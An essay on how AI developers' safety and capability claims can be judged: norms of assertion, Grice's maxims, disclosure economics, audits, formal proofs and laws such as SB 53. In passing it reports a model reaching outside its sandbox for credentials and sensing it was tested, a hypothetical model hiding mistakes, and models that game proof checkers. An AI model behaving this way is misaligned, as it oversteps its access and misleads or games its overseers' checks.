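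The case for a rule that people may assert only what they know comes largely from how people talk. "Whales are mammals, but I don't know that they are" sounds contradictory, although both halves could be true. People also respond to assertions by asking "How do you know?" The philosopher Matthew Benton infers that speakers represent themselves as knowing what they assert, and he explains this by the rule. Graham accepts this claim about speakers for the sake of argument but disputes the explanation. Plain statements may instead contain a silent "I know" in their grammar, as the philosopher Peter van Elswyk has proposed. That would explain, without such a rule, why the whale sentence sounds contradictory.

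Graham then turns to experiments on which rule people enforce. In 2013 the philosopher John Turri asked participants about Maria, a watch collector who keeps an extremely accurate inventory. A guest asks whether she owns a particular Rolex. The inventory lists it, correctly in one version of the story and wrongly in the other. When the inventory was wrong, over 80% of participants said Maria should not tell the guest she owns the watch, compared with 3% when it was right. Turri concluded that people require assertions to be true.

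But the word "should" is ambiguous. Saying that Maria should not give that answer can mean that she would break a rule by giving it, or that she would fail to do what she wants, which is to tell the truth. Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann repeated the experiment, and 180 of their 202 participants said that Maria should not give the answer. They asked half of these 180 to choose between two reasons, and 64% answered that she would fail to do what she intended but would not break a rule.

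When the story described Maria's false answer in the past tense, 155 of 200 participants found nothing wrong with it. When Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel asked directly whether she was permitted to give it, nearly 77% said yes.

Defenders of the knowledge norm reply that participants were excusing Maria for breaking a rule. People do sometimes confuse an excuse with permission. Turri described a driver who was speeding because a mechanic's mistake had made her speedometer inaccurate. Only about half of the participants said that she was doing anything incorrect, but well over 90% agreed that she had broken a rule when they could say she had done so inadvertently. Marsili and Wiegmann offered the same option to the 155 participants who had accepted Maria's answer, and 139 of them still said that she had broken no rule. In a version with different wording, about a quarter chose the excuse.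 Graham concludes that knowledge makes an assertion a good one, but that people permit assertions based on less than knowledge.

These results support the norm of justified belief for everyday conversation. They are weaker evidence about AI companies, because Maria gains nothing by saying she owns the watch. Participants might be stricter with a dealer trying to sell it, and Graham allows that the norm may vary with context. Maria also relies on a careful inventory she did not compile to impress her guest. A developer's tests give its claims comparable support only if its staff look for failures as carefully as for successes.

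#### An uncertain test

The four norms differ on what a developer should say when its evidence is incomplete. Suppose a developer runs 300 independent trials to see whether a model deletes files without permission, and the model never does. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1% under the test conditions, but it does not show that the rate is zero. The developer is considering two statements.

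| What the norm requires | "The model never deletes files without permission" | "Under conditions like those in our test, it does so less than 1% of the time" |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Not permitted | Doubtful, because the evidence is only a matter of odds |
| Truth | Permitted only if the model never does it | Permitted only if the rate really is below 1% |
| Justified belief | Not permitted | Permitted if the test was sound |
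| Belief | Permitted if the developer believes it | Permitted if the developer believes it |

The doubt in the first row comes from an argument about lotteries. Many philosophers think that someone who has seen only the odds does not know that a particular ticket has lost, however unlikely it was to win. If they are right, and if the same is true of test results, the knowledge norm would rule out many statistical claims about AI models. The truth norm is hard to use because the developer can't look up the true rate before it speaks. The belief norm is easy to follow but would let an enthusiastic developer say almost anything. The justified belief norm is the most useful guide of the four because a developer can examine its evidence before it publishes.

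All four norms permit the sentence "It deleted no files without permission in 300 trials" if the developer's records are correct. But the developer would be more honest if it also added the second statement from the table and explained what the test left out, rather than cautiously reporting only what happened and leaving the conclusions to readers. Many readers will conclude from the first sentence alone that the model never deletes files without permission, and the developer knows more than they do about how far the result generalizes.

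English also has words for claims weaker than assertions. Green compares them by what they commit the speaker to. Someone who asserts something has to believe it and provide strong justification if challenged. Someone who conjectures it needs some reason to think it true and must be ready to find out. Someone who presumes it has to treat it as true. OpenAI's August statement that it could not rule out a "Critical" cybersecurity ability in Astra was a presumption in this sense, if the company then acted as though the model had the ability. OpenAI could have written "we presume" instead of using a bare label, and readers would have understood without an industry definition.

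### When a company speaks

The norms refer to what a speaker believes or knows, but the speaker of a system card is a company. In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that a group can assert something through a spokesperson who has the authority to speak for it. A system card published under the company's name is a clear case. Kevin Weil's post about the Erdős problems is less clear, because readers could not easily tell whether Weil, a vice president, was speaking for OpenAI or for himself.

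According to Lackey, a group lies when it states something it believes is false, intending to deceive. This definition depends on what it means for a group to believe something. Some philosophers hold that a group believes whatever its members jointly accept as the group's position. Lackey objects that a tobacco company whose managers all know smoking is harmful could then adopt the position that smoking is harmless and tell customers so without lying. In her view, what a group believes depends on what a significant share of its operative members (those with the relevant authority) believe, and on whether their reasons fit together.

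A large AI developer can easily publish a falsehood that no employee would have told. Suppose a test team finds that a model hides its mistakes in 12% of long tasks. The team sends a summary to a manager, who shortens it, and a writer who has seen only the short version sincerely writes that the model "rarely hides mistakes". The testers never read the final text. No individual has lied, and the company probably hasn't either if the people in charge of the text believed it. But the company had the 12% figure, so it had no good justification for the claim and, under the norm of justified belief, was not entitled to make it.

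A company that wants to be honest on its own needs more than sincere writers. The people who ran a test have to see the sentence that describes it before publication, and they need the authority to change or remove that sentence. A company can introduce this procedure without consulting anyone else.

### Safety cases and the maxims

Kaas and Habli (2024) apply this kind of philosophy directly to safety claims in *Assuring AI safety*. They build on the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a given context. Engineers use safety cases in fields such as medicine and aviation, where a failure can kill people. Safety cases were introduced partly because older safety rules encouraged companies to tick boxes without understanding their risks.

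Kaas and Habli argue that a claim backed by a safety case is a claim to fallible knowledge. Someone with good reasons from a reliable process can know that a system is safe, even though those reasons don't rule out all error. They don't think AI systems allow anything stronger, because developers can't fully explain how a neural network reaches its outputs, and a system may work well in one place and badly in another. In their main example, a program predicts when hospital patients can breathe without a ventilator. If the program learned from patients in London, its predictions may be wrong for patients in Tokyo.

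This account is in some tension with the knowledge norm, because nobody can know something false, as knowledge is usually defined. If a system with an excellent safety case turns out to be dangerous, its developer never knew that the system was safe. The developer therefore broke the knowledge norm by claiming that it was, even though it could not have noticed this beforehand. The norm of justified belief permits the original claim but requires the developer to withdraw it once the danger becomes clear.

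Kaas and Habli also separate the facts in a safety claim from the standard used to judge them. An engineer may call an elevator safe because its cables can hold a hundred times the heaviest load. Someone else may accept that figure but require a thousand times. "Low risk" combines a fact and a standard in the same way, and readers can't challenge either one until the developer states them separately.

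To judge how well a developer communicates such a claim, Kaas and Habli use the maxims that Grice proposed for cooperative conversation:

- **Quantity:** Give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** Do not say what you believe to be false or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- **Relation:** Be relevant.
- **Manner:** Be clear, which means being brief and orderly and avoiding obscure or ambiguous expressions.

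They consider relevance the most important because the right answer depends on who is asking. A developer need only tell a colleague that the ventilator program achieved an "AUC-ROC value of 0.94", but a doctor may need to hear what this measure is and how it relates to patients' safety.

Kaas and Habli's imagined dialogues show how the maxims work and how much the maxims leave to the speaker's judgment. In one, a regulator asks why the program uses ethnicity, gender and age. The developer replies that these features have almost no influence on its predictions, and admits under further questioning that it has not trained a version without them. That is a good answer, partly because it exposes a gap in the evidence. In another, a patient asks how the doctor can be sure that the program will be right. The doctor says there are always risks, then expresses confidence in the program. Kaas and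 Habli consider this sufficient for a patient without technical training. But the doctor gives no error rate, and such a patient could understand that the program is wrong in, say, five cases out of a hundred.

### A safety claim rewritten

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe behavior by the model in high-stakes situations as low. The maxims suggest several changes to this sentence. Manner calls for a definition of "low", and quantity for the main test result. Quality requires a statement of what the evidence can't support. Relation depends on the reader, who in this example is an IT manager deciding whether to give the model access to company files. A version for this manager might read:

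> We tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a closed-off computing environment that we deliberately weakened. The model used credentials or files from outside that environment in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Most of the tasks had no solution inside the environment, so the model may do this less often on your own tasks. But it voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than its recent predecessors, so it may behave worse in real use. We rate the risk as low, meaning we think the chance of harm H within a year is below X. This is our judgment, and the test does not measure it directly. We would have rated the risk higher if the rate had been above Y.

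H, X and Y stand for a type of harm and two numbers that Anthropic would have to supply. The other facts come from what Anthropic has already published about the model, so the new version mainly puts them next to the rating. The new version also separates the measured rate from the standard Anthropic uses to call the risk low, as Kaas and Habli recommend. A reader who thinks X is too high can accept the test result and reject the rating.

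The paragraph focuses on the most important doubt, which is whether the model behaves differently when it believes the situation is real. If the scenarios were independent, the standard error of the 3.1% would be √(0.031 × 0.969 / 1,800), or about 0.4 percentage points. Testing thousands more scenarios of the same kind would reduce that error but would not resolve the doubt. Reporting only a margin of error would therefore make the result look more certain than it is.

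The new version is more than 100 words, many times as long as the original, and journalists will shorten it. The developer can write the short version itself: "Mythos 5.2 reached outside a weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios; we judge the risk low, but it may have recognized the tests." This sentence keeps the result, the judgment and the main doubt together, and readers can understand it without learning an industry term. The manager still can't use it to determine whether a rival's model is safer, because the rival may have used different scenarios.

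### Sellers and cooperation

Grice's maxims assume that people in a conversation are cooperating, but a developer is usually trying to sell something. A customer wants to know about a model's faults, while the developer may earn more by not disclosing them. Kaas and Habli do not resolve this conflict. They describe the purpose of the exchange as persuading the listener that the system is safe, and they assume that the claim is true, but a developer making a false claim could be just as clear, relevant and persuasive.

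Without cooperation, readers also lose many of the inferences that Grice described. If we ask a friend where John spends the summer and she answers "Somewhere in Canada", we infer that she doesn't know exactly where, but we can't infer that about a travel agent who charges for addresses. Similarly, when a system card omits tests for biological risk, the developer may not have run them, or may have run them and found nothing, or found something alarming. Readers can't tell which, so an honest developer has to write "we did not test for this" or "we tested for this and are withholding the details because they could help an attacker".

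The best reply to the objection is that Grice required little cooperation. The participants need a common purpose, or at least a direction for the conversation that both accept. A buyer and a seller disagree about the price, but both usually need the buyer to understand what is for sale. A developer that sells the same model to a hospital for years has a further reason to describe it accurately, since the hospital will discover many of the model's faults. Davidson's theory assumes even less. Lewis's coordination problems require common interests, but as Armstrong reads Davidson, people can interpret one another even when their interests conflict. For example, customers regularly understand exactly what a salesperson means and decide not to believe it.

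A developer can also use the maxims as rules for its own conduct, whether or not its readers cooperate or its rivals are honest. Before it publishes a sentence, it can check whether it has adequate evidence, whether an important condition is missing, and whether a stranger would understand the words the way the developer does. Readers who have learned to discount everything AI companies publish may discount this sentence too. That would make it less effective, but it would still be honest.

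The seller's interests cause a more serious problem by biasing the company's own judgment. The developer decides which evidence is adequate and which facts are relevant, and people tend to demand less evidence for conclusions that benefit them. An employee with shares in the company may sincerely dismiss a bad result as noise but accept a good one. Clear definitions don't correct this, because the employee would apply them with the same bias. The company can reduce the bias by publishing, before a test, which result would change its rating. It can also reward employees who find faults in its claims.

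Even then, readers see only the finished text. The rewritten paragraph makes clear what Anthropic is claiming and what it doubts, but readers can't use it to check whether the model reached outside the environment in 3.1% of the scenarios or in 13%, because a developer that had invented the figure could publish the same paragraph.

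## The view that claims need outside checks

People who want outside checks care less about a developer's wording than about verifiable evidence, which the developer can withhold but can't falsify. A proof that a computer can check is verifiable, and so is a benchmark score for a model with downloadable weights, because anyone with enough computing power can rerun the test. A rating such as "low risk" usually isn't verifiable unless someone outside the company has seen the evidence behind it.

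Some economists have argued that sellers will voluntarily publish verifiable evidence, even when it is unflattering. If that held for AI, making claims checkable would be enough, because competition for customers would lead developers to publish the evidence.

### The unraveling argument

The economist Sanford Grossman made this argument in a 1981 article on warranties, and Milgrom (1981) made it about a salesperson and a buyer in *Good News and Bad News*. Suppose AI models come in four levels of safety, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with a quarter of models at each level. Every developer knows its model's level and can either publish proof of it or stay silent. Customers pay more for a model the safer they think it is.

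If customers assume that a silent developer's model is average, they rate it 2.5. Developers at levels 3 and 4 can get a higher rating by publishing, so they publish. The developers that remain silent are then all at level 1 or 2, and customers who realize this lower their estimate to 1.5. Now developers at level 2 gain by publishing too. Only developers at level 1 stay silent, so customers can infer their level from their silence. Economists call this process unraveling.

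Milgrom proved a more general version, in which a salesperson has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal some or describe them vaguely, but may not report anything false. Because the salesperson can always report everything, they will choose a different report only if it makes the buyer at least as optimistic as the full data would. The buyer's estimate is therefore never lower than the full data justify. But a buyer who understands how the salesperson chooses reports is right on average, so their estimate could be too high in some cases only if it were too low in others. Since it is never too low, it is never too high either, and the salesperson has hidden nothing that matters to the buyer.

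In this version the buyer can tell when the salesperson is holding something back, which readers of a launch post usually can't. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesperson then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes every omitted fact is no better than the worst reported one. Suppose a developer runs 40 comparable tests and lists the best 14. Readers can discount the list accordingly only if they have some idea how many tests were run.

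Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the research on this subject, list eight conditions for unraveling:

- Products differ in quality along a single, well-defined scale.
- Sellers know the quality of their own products, and buyers don't.
- Disclosure costs nothing.
- Sellers don't react strategically to one another, either because there is only one or because the market is fully competitive.
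- Buyers will pay something for any improvement in quality.
- Buyers are all alike.
- Buyers draw correct conclusions from silence.
- Everyone knows how quality varies across the market.

The market for AI models violates several of these. Models differ in many ways at once, and a few large developers watch each other closely. Disclosure harms the developer when test details could help an attacker or a competitor. In the example with four levels, publishing raises customers' estimate of a level 2 model from 1.5 to 2. If the harm from publishing is equivalent to losing 0.6 levels, the developer will stay silent.

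A developer may also worry about what its evidence reveals about the whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, which were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others. A developer whose model is somewhat less likely than its rivals' to cause a disaster is in a similar position, because proving this would remind customers that any of the models might cause one.

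The condition that sellers know their own quality is especially doubtful for safety. *Certification Design with Common Values* recounts a result by the economist Ronald Dye, who showed in 1985 that sellers with bad news can hide among sellers with no news. Suppose half of all developers have never tested their models for some danger. If the tested developers at levels 1 and 2 stay silent as well, the average level of the silent group is

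(50% × 2.5 + 12.5% × 1 + 12.5% × 2) / 75% ≈ 2.2.

A level 2 developer does better in this group than it would by publishing, so the unraveling stops at level 3. This may be the usual situation for dangerous abilities, since few releases in surveys such as the one of Chinese developers come with any published safety results. It also makes an honest "we did not test for this" less convincing, because a developer with alarming results could write the same sentence.

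Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in laboratory experiments. In their game, a sender with private information could disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, so the unraveling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence.

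When some customers are too trusting, a developer with a poor product can benefit from staying silent. Suppose 80% of customers assume a silent developer is at level 2.5, while the other 20% correctly infer that silent developers are at level 1 or 2 and estimate 1.5. The average estimate is 2.3, so a level 2 developer gains by staying silent. Feedback was important in the experiment, which suggests that unraveling will work better for capability claims than for safety claims, since customers rarely get feedback on the risk of a catastrophe.

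### Two audits of published claims

The unraveling argument applies only to claims that somebody outside the company can check. Two audits from 2026 suggest that outsiders cannot check most published claims about AI models.

*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury) examines whether an outsider could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only the information released with the claims. It rates the reproducibility of each claim on a six-field rubric. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to what an outsider would need for the evaluation.

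A developer could fix the first two problems on its own by writing more precisely, but not the third, because outsiders can't repeat a test if the developer keeps the tasks, the test software or the model to itself. Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept. It covers only 61 claims, so even if they were a random sample of all such claims, the true share could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower.

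Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, rated a larger sample of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The scale followed principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that issues guidance on AI.

| Rating | All claims | Safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 38.1% | 26.3% |
| In between | 41.8% | 45.6% |
| Unsubstantiated | 20.1% | 28.1% |

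Safety claims did worst, likely in part because they add judgment to the test results. Mahule's interval for the share of well-supported claims, 33.5% to 42.8%, reflects sampling error, but a different rater might have drawn the line between "well supported" and "in between" elsewhere.

Mahule's claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that tests many companies' models. The result describes AI documentation in general, and claims in the long system cards from OpenAI or Anthropic might be better or worse supported. The result also isn't comparable with Chaudhury's 21%, since a developer can support a claim well by describing a careful test that nobody else can repeat.

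Neither audit measured how many of the claims were true. A developer can report an accurate result without releasing enough for others to confirm it. Both audits also gave minor claims the same weight as claims about serious risks such as biological weapons, so the percentages don't show how many of the claims that matter to the public can be checked.

### Proofs and panels

Outside checks work best in mathematics, where OpenAI and Anthropic now make some of their most impressive capability claims. Mathematicians can't personally verify every result they use, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Lean, a program introduced in 2013, reduces this problem by checking proofs that people or AI models have rewritten as code. Its creator, de Moura, says in his talk *Lean* (2026) that the program relies on a small trusted core, and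 that users can export a proof and have it checked independently. A reader who does this doesn't need to trust the developer or its model.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that each solution came with a Lean certificate. The certificates do not verify the computing cost OpenAI announced, which The Next Web put at roughly $2,000 for all ten solutions. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, understood OpenAI to mean less than $2,000 for each, so the two readings differ by up to a factor of ten. Willison also noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent similar amounts on without finding a solution.

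On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. The Xena Project, which promotes Lean in mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers included computer-checkable proof code. Readers of the other 400 or so have to rely on OpenAI or on mathematicians who work through the text.

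OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Lean would have rejected a formal proof that depended on such an error, although a paper can contain a mistake that its formal proof doesn't. The withdrawal also shows the value of publishing the full argument, because nobody outside the company could have found the mistake if OpenAI had announced only that its model had made progress on 372 problems.

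A formal proof can be correct and still not support the claim in the paper. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) separates the claim an author makes, the artifact a computer runs, and the verdict the computer returns. The proof checker Lean gives a reliable verdict on the artifact, but it can't check whether the artifact matches the claim. For example, if a paper claims that a statement holds for all whole numbers but the formal version covers only even ones, Lean would still accept a correct proof of the formal version. The risk of a mismatch grows when an AI model writes the formal version and keeps revising it until Lean accepts it, because this process also rewards the model for replacing the author's argument with an easier one.

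Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. A proof checker could have confirmed the solutions in Kevin Weil's post about the Erdős problems without showing that they were already in the literature. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), OpenAI says it takes responsibility for the correctness of its results, but its critics want it to follow the other standards of academic research as well. Correct proofs also don't show how reliable a model is. In *First Proof submissions*, an account of its entries in a mathematics challenge, OpenAI wrote that people had selected some of the proofs as the best of a few attempts.

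Readers need experts to explain what a proof means in practice. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results, and Lean had checked the proofs. Three papers support the security of some of these methods, but the fourth describes a new attack that a quantum computer could carry out on certain lattice problems. Lean can confirm that the attack works as stated, but not whether a particular bank's encryption is still safe.

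In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards based on lattices. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organizations to keep moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. On December 3, NIST, the US standards agency, said it remained confident in its standards. The panel's forecast could be wrong, but other cryptographers can challenge it because Anthropic published the mathematics. Experts who review a safety rating can rarely do this because much of the evidence is private.

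### Testers and auditors

Most claims about AI models can't be proved mathematically, so outsiders have to test the models themselves. Their results sometimes considerably change what is known about a model, as Epoch AI's did for o3 and the UK AI Security Institute's did for Mythos 5.

Outside test reports often leave out information that readers need to interpret them. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a standard set of facts to include in such reports. The set has six parts:

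- who the evaluators are
- what they evaluated
- how they did it
- what access and resources they had
- how they were chosen and paid, which the authors call integrity
- who reviewed the work

Evaluators should also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 evaluation reports on these nine points, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive information. The reports date from 2023 to early 2025 and include some by developers and some by outside testers. They averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity.

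The seven reports by outside testers (METR, Apollo Research and government institutes) scored an average of about 1.0 across all nine points, compared with 0.8 for the 13 reports by developers. But none of the seven earned a point for integrity, and none described how the testers were chosen or paid, which readers need to know to judge the testers' independence. The scores measure only reporting, so a badly run test could still score well if its report was candid.

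*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims using deep access to non-public information, including records, staff interviews and the inner workings of models. Audits would go beyond testing individual models to examine the whole company, including its internal use of models. Four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) would indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

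| Level | Status | What auditors can establish |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Peak of current practice, and a suggested minimum for frontier AI | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company tells them |
| AAL-2 | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers | More about risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements |
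| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | Much more with fewer assumptions; at AAL-4, that the company is not deceiving them in any significant way |

An auditor at the lowest level might rerun the scenarios behind Anthropic's 3.1% sandbox rate for Mythos 5.2 and get a similar rate, but would probably have to take Anthropic's word that it had not discarded other scenarios with worse results. An auditor with access to the full test records could check this too, but would need methods that don't exist yet to be sure the records were complete.

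Brundage and colleagues make a plausible case that public documents alone can't justify trust. But several of them work for organizations that test or certify AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could gain from a large auditing industry. Current practice also reaches only the lowest of their four levels, so an "audited" claim today deserves less confidence than most readers would assume, since they know the word from company accounts.

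### Who pays the checkers

An evaluator that depends on a developer for money or access has a reason to be lenient. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and Dranove and Jin describe how this may encourage generous ratings, a concern that grew after the 2008 financial crisis. They also cite research on car exhaust inspectors, who may pass cars that should fail, because a reputation for easy passes attracts customers.

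Competition among evaluators can make this worse. Suppose three testers measure the same model without bias, each with a standard error of 5 percentage points. A developer that commissions all three and publishes only the best result will overstate its model's score by about 4 points on average, even though every tester was honest. LMArena allowed the same kind of selection when it let companies publish only the best of many model variants.

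Disclosing conflicts of interest, as Staufer and colleagues recommend, may not be enough. Dranove and Jin recount an argument by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore that such disclosure can backfire, because people don't discount biased advice as much as they should and the adviser may feel free to exaggerate after admitting the bias.

Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that prevent developers from shopping for a favorable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and research into other ways to pay for audits. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of public companies in the United States. Many local motor vehicle departments test exhaust inspectors anonymously, and a supervisor of AI auditors could similarly give them a model with a known flaw to see whether they find it.

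Payment from a developer doesn't always determine an evaluator's results. Epoch AI built FrontierMath with OpenAI's money and still published a score far below the one OpenAI had announced. An evaluator that takes no money from developers may have other biases, since alarming findings can help a tester's career.

### Access and secrecy

Most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers who grant more access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can influence the assessment's timing and scope and whether its results are published.

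Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret, such as the details of biological tests and the weights of their models. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team examine the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. The public would get a summary, while the board and in some cases regulators would get the full report. This protects the secrets, but the public must then trust the auditor instead of judging the evidence itself.

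Some claims are hard to check even with good access. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that existing privacy and consumer protection agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate misleading disclosures about training data, and that technical barriers still hinder verifying such disclosures through access to the model. A satisfactory audit can also go out of date within weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to state the conditions under which they remain valid.

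### Checks that mislead

Technical methods might let outsiders verify a claim without seeing the secrets behind it. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* discusses one such method for model specs, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. In July 2025, an unauthorized change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to make frequent antisemitic comments. A developer could use a signature from the hardware that runs a model to prove that it is using the instructions it published.

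Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, warn against relying on cryptographic and statistical checks of a company's conduct. To design such a check, researchers have to translate a messy question about that conduct into something a computer can calculate. Paris and colleagues argue that the assumptions behind these translations are often wrong, and that dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes. A check can then leave people worse off than before, because they trust a company they would otherwise have watched more closely.

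Suppose a developer provides a cryptographic proof that a particular model scored 82% on a particular test. The proof rules out an invented score, but the developer might have trained the model on the test questions, might sell its customers a different model, or might use the score to support a safety claim that the test doesn't address. Formal proofs in mathematics have a similar problem, but a mathematician can read the theorem and check that it matches the paper, whereas the customer may not have access to the model or the test.

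Paris and colleagues still call for verification that combines technical checks with other kinds. Their objection is most serious when a check replaces other scrutiny. A hardware signature remains useful to an auditor who also asks how the developer chose the model's instructions and whether the model follows them.

Checks also influence which claims developers make. Chan supports publishing evidence of how well models follow their specs, but warns that pressure to show good results could lead developers to make the specs vaguer or leave out behavior that is hard to achieve. According to research cited by Dranove and Jin, hospitals may have responded similarly to published death rates, by avoiding the sickest patients. An auditor who verifies only the claims a developer has chosen to make will miss these omissions, so Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set their own criteria.

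A developer that expects to fail an audit on those terms can refuse it. Refusing will do it little harm if customers judge silence as leniently as many receivers did in the experiments by Jin and colleagues.

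## The view that law must set the terms

Without a legal requirement, a developer can refuse an audit or decline to publish a system card. Supporters of binding rules want to remove that choice. A law applies even to companies that would rather stay silent, and it can set the minimum each must publish and penalize false statements.

Binding rules might also help a developer that wants to commit itself but fears falling behind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep their promises. A rule that bound every competitor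 would remove that reason for dropping the promise.

As of December 2026, laws of this kind are in force in California and the European Union. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models, with fines possible since August 2026 |
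| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained such a model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must each publish and follow a safety framework. It must explain, among other things, how the developer sets its thresholds for dangerous abilities, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally.

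SB 53 does not set the thresholds, and a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore makes a company's promises legally binding but lets the company decide how much to promise.

Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. For smaller companies, this is a short list of facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information is enough. Google's delay with the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would be harder to defend today, because SB 53 has no general exception for releases that a company calls experimental. But a summary can satisfy the law without stating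 how many attempts the model had, how hard the testers tried, or what result would have changed the decision.

SB 53 bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not misstate how they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts a developer that spoke in good faith, as long as what it said was reasonable given the circumstances.

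The exception requires a statement to be both made in good faith and reasonable, conditions that resemble the norm of justified belief. The invented company sincerely wrote that its model "rarely hides mistakes", despite its testers' figure of 12%. If that sentence had concerned catastrophic risk, the company could have pleaded good faith, but it would have struggled to show that the sentence was reasonable. A company therefore can't escape the ban just by keeping its writers ignorant.

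The ban doesn't cover most claims in a launch post. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. The ban normally wouldn't cover a false benchmark score in mathematics or a false claim that a model "solves most software tasks".

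Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties, and the penalty clause names only large developers. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue, roughly the rate Gallagher reports for Anthropic, takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum for the same company would be about $600 million. Penalties for several violations could add up, however, and a lawsuit over a false safety claim would also damage a company's reputation.

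Some critics worry that the ban will make developers say less. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the safest response is to avoid discussing catastrophic risk. A large developer can't avoid the subject entirely, because its transparency report must include its risk assessments in some form. But interviews and blog posts are optional, and a cautious lawyer might well advise an employee not to speculate in public about how a model could cause a disaster.

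### Who checks

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people unprotected if they wait. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

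SB 53 relies much more on trust in developers than on verification. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does protect employees who work on these risks if they report violations. It also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of risks from internal use of their models, but the developers write these summaries themselves, and the summaries are confidential. Ziosi and co-authors acknowledge that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

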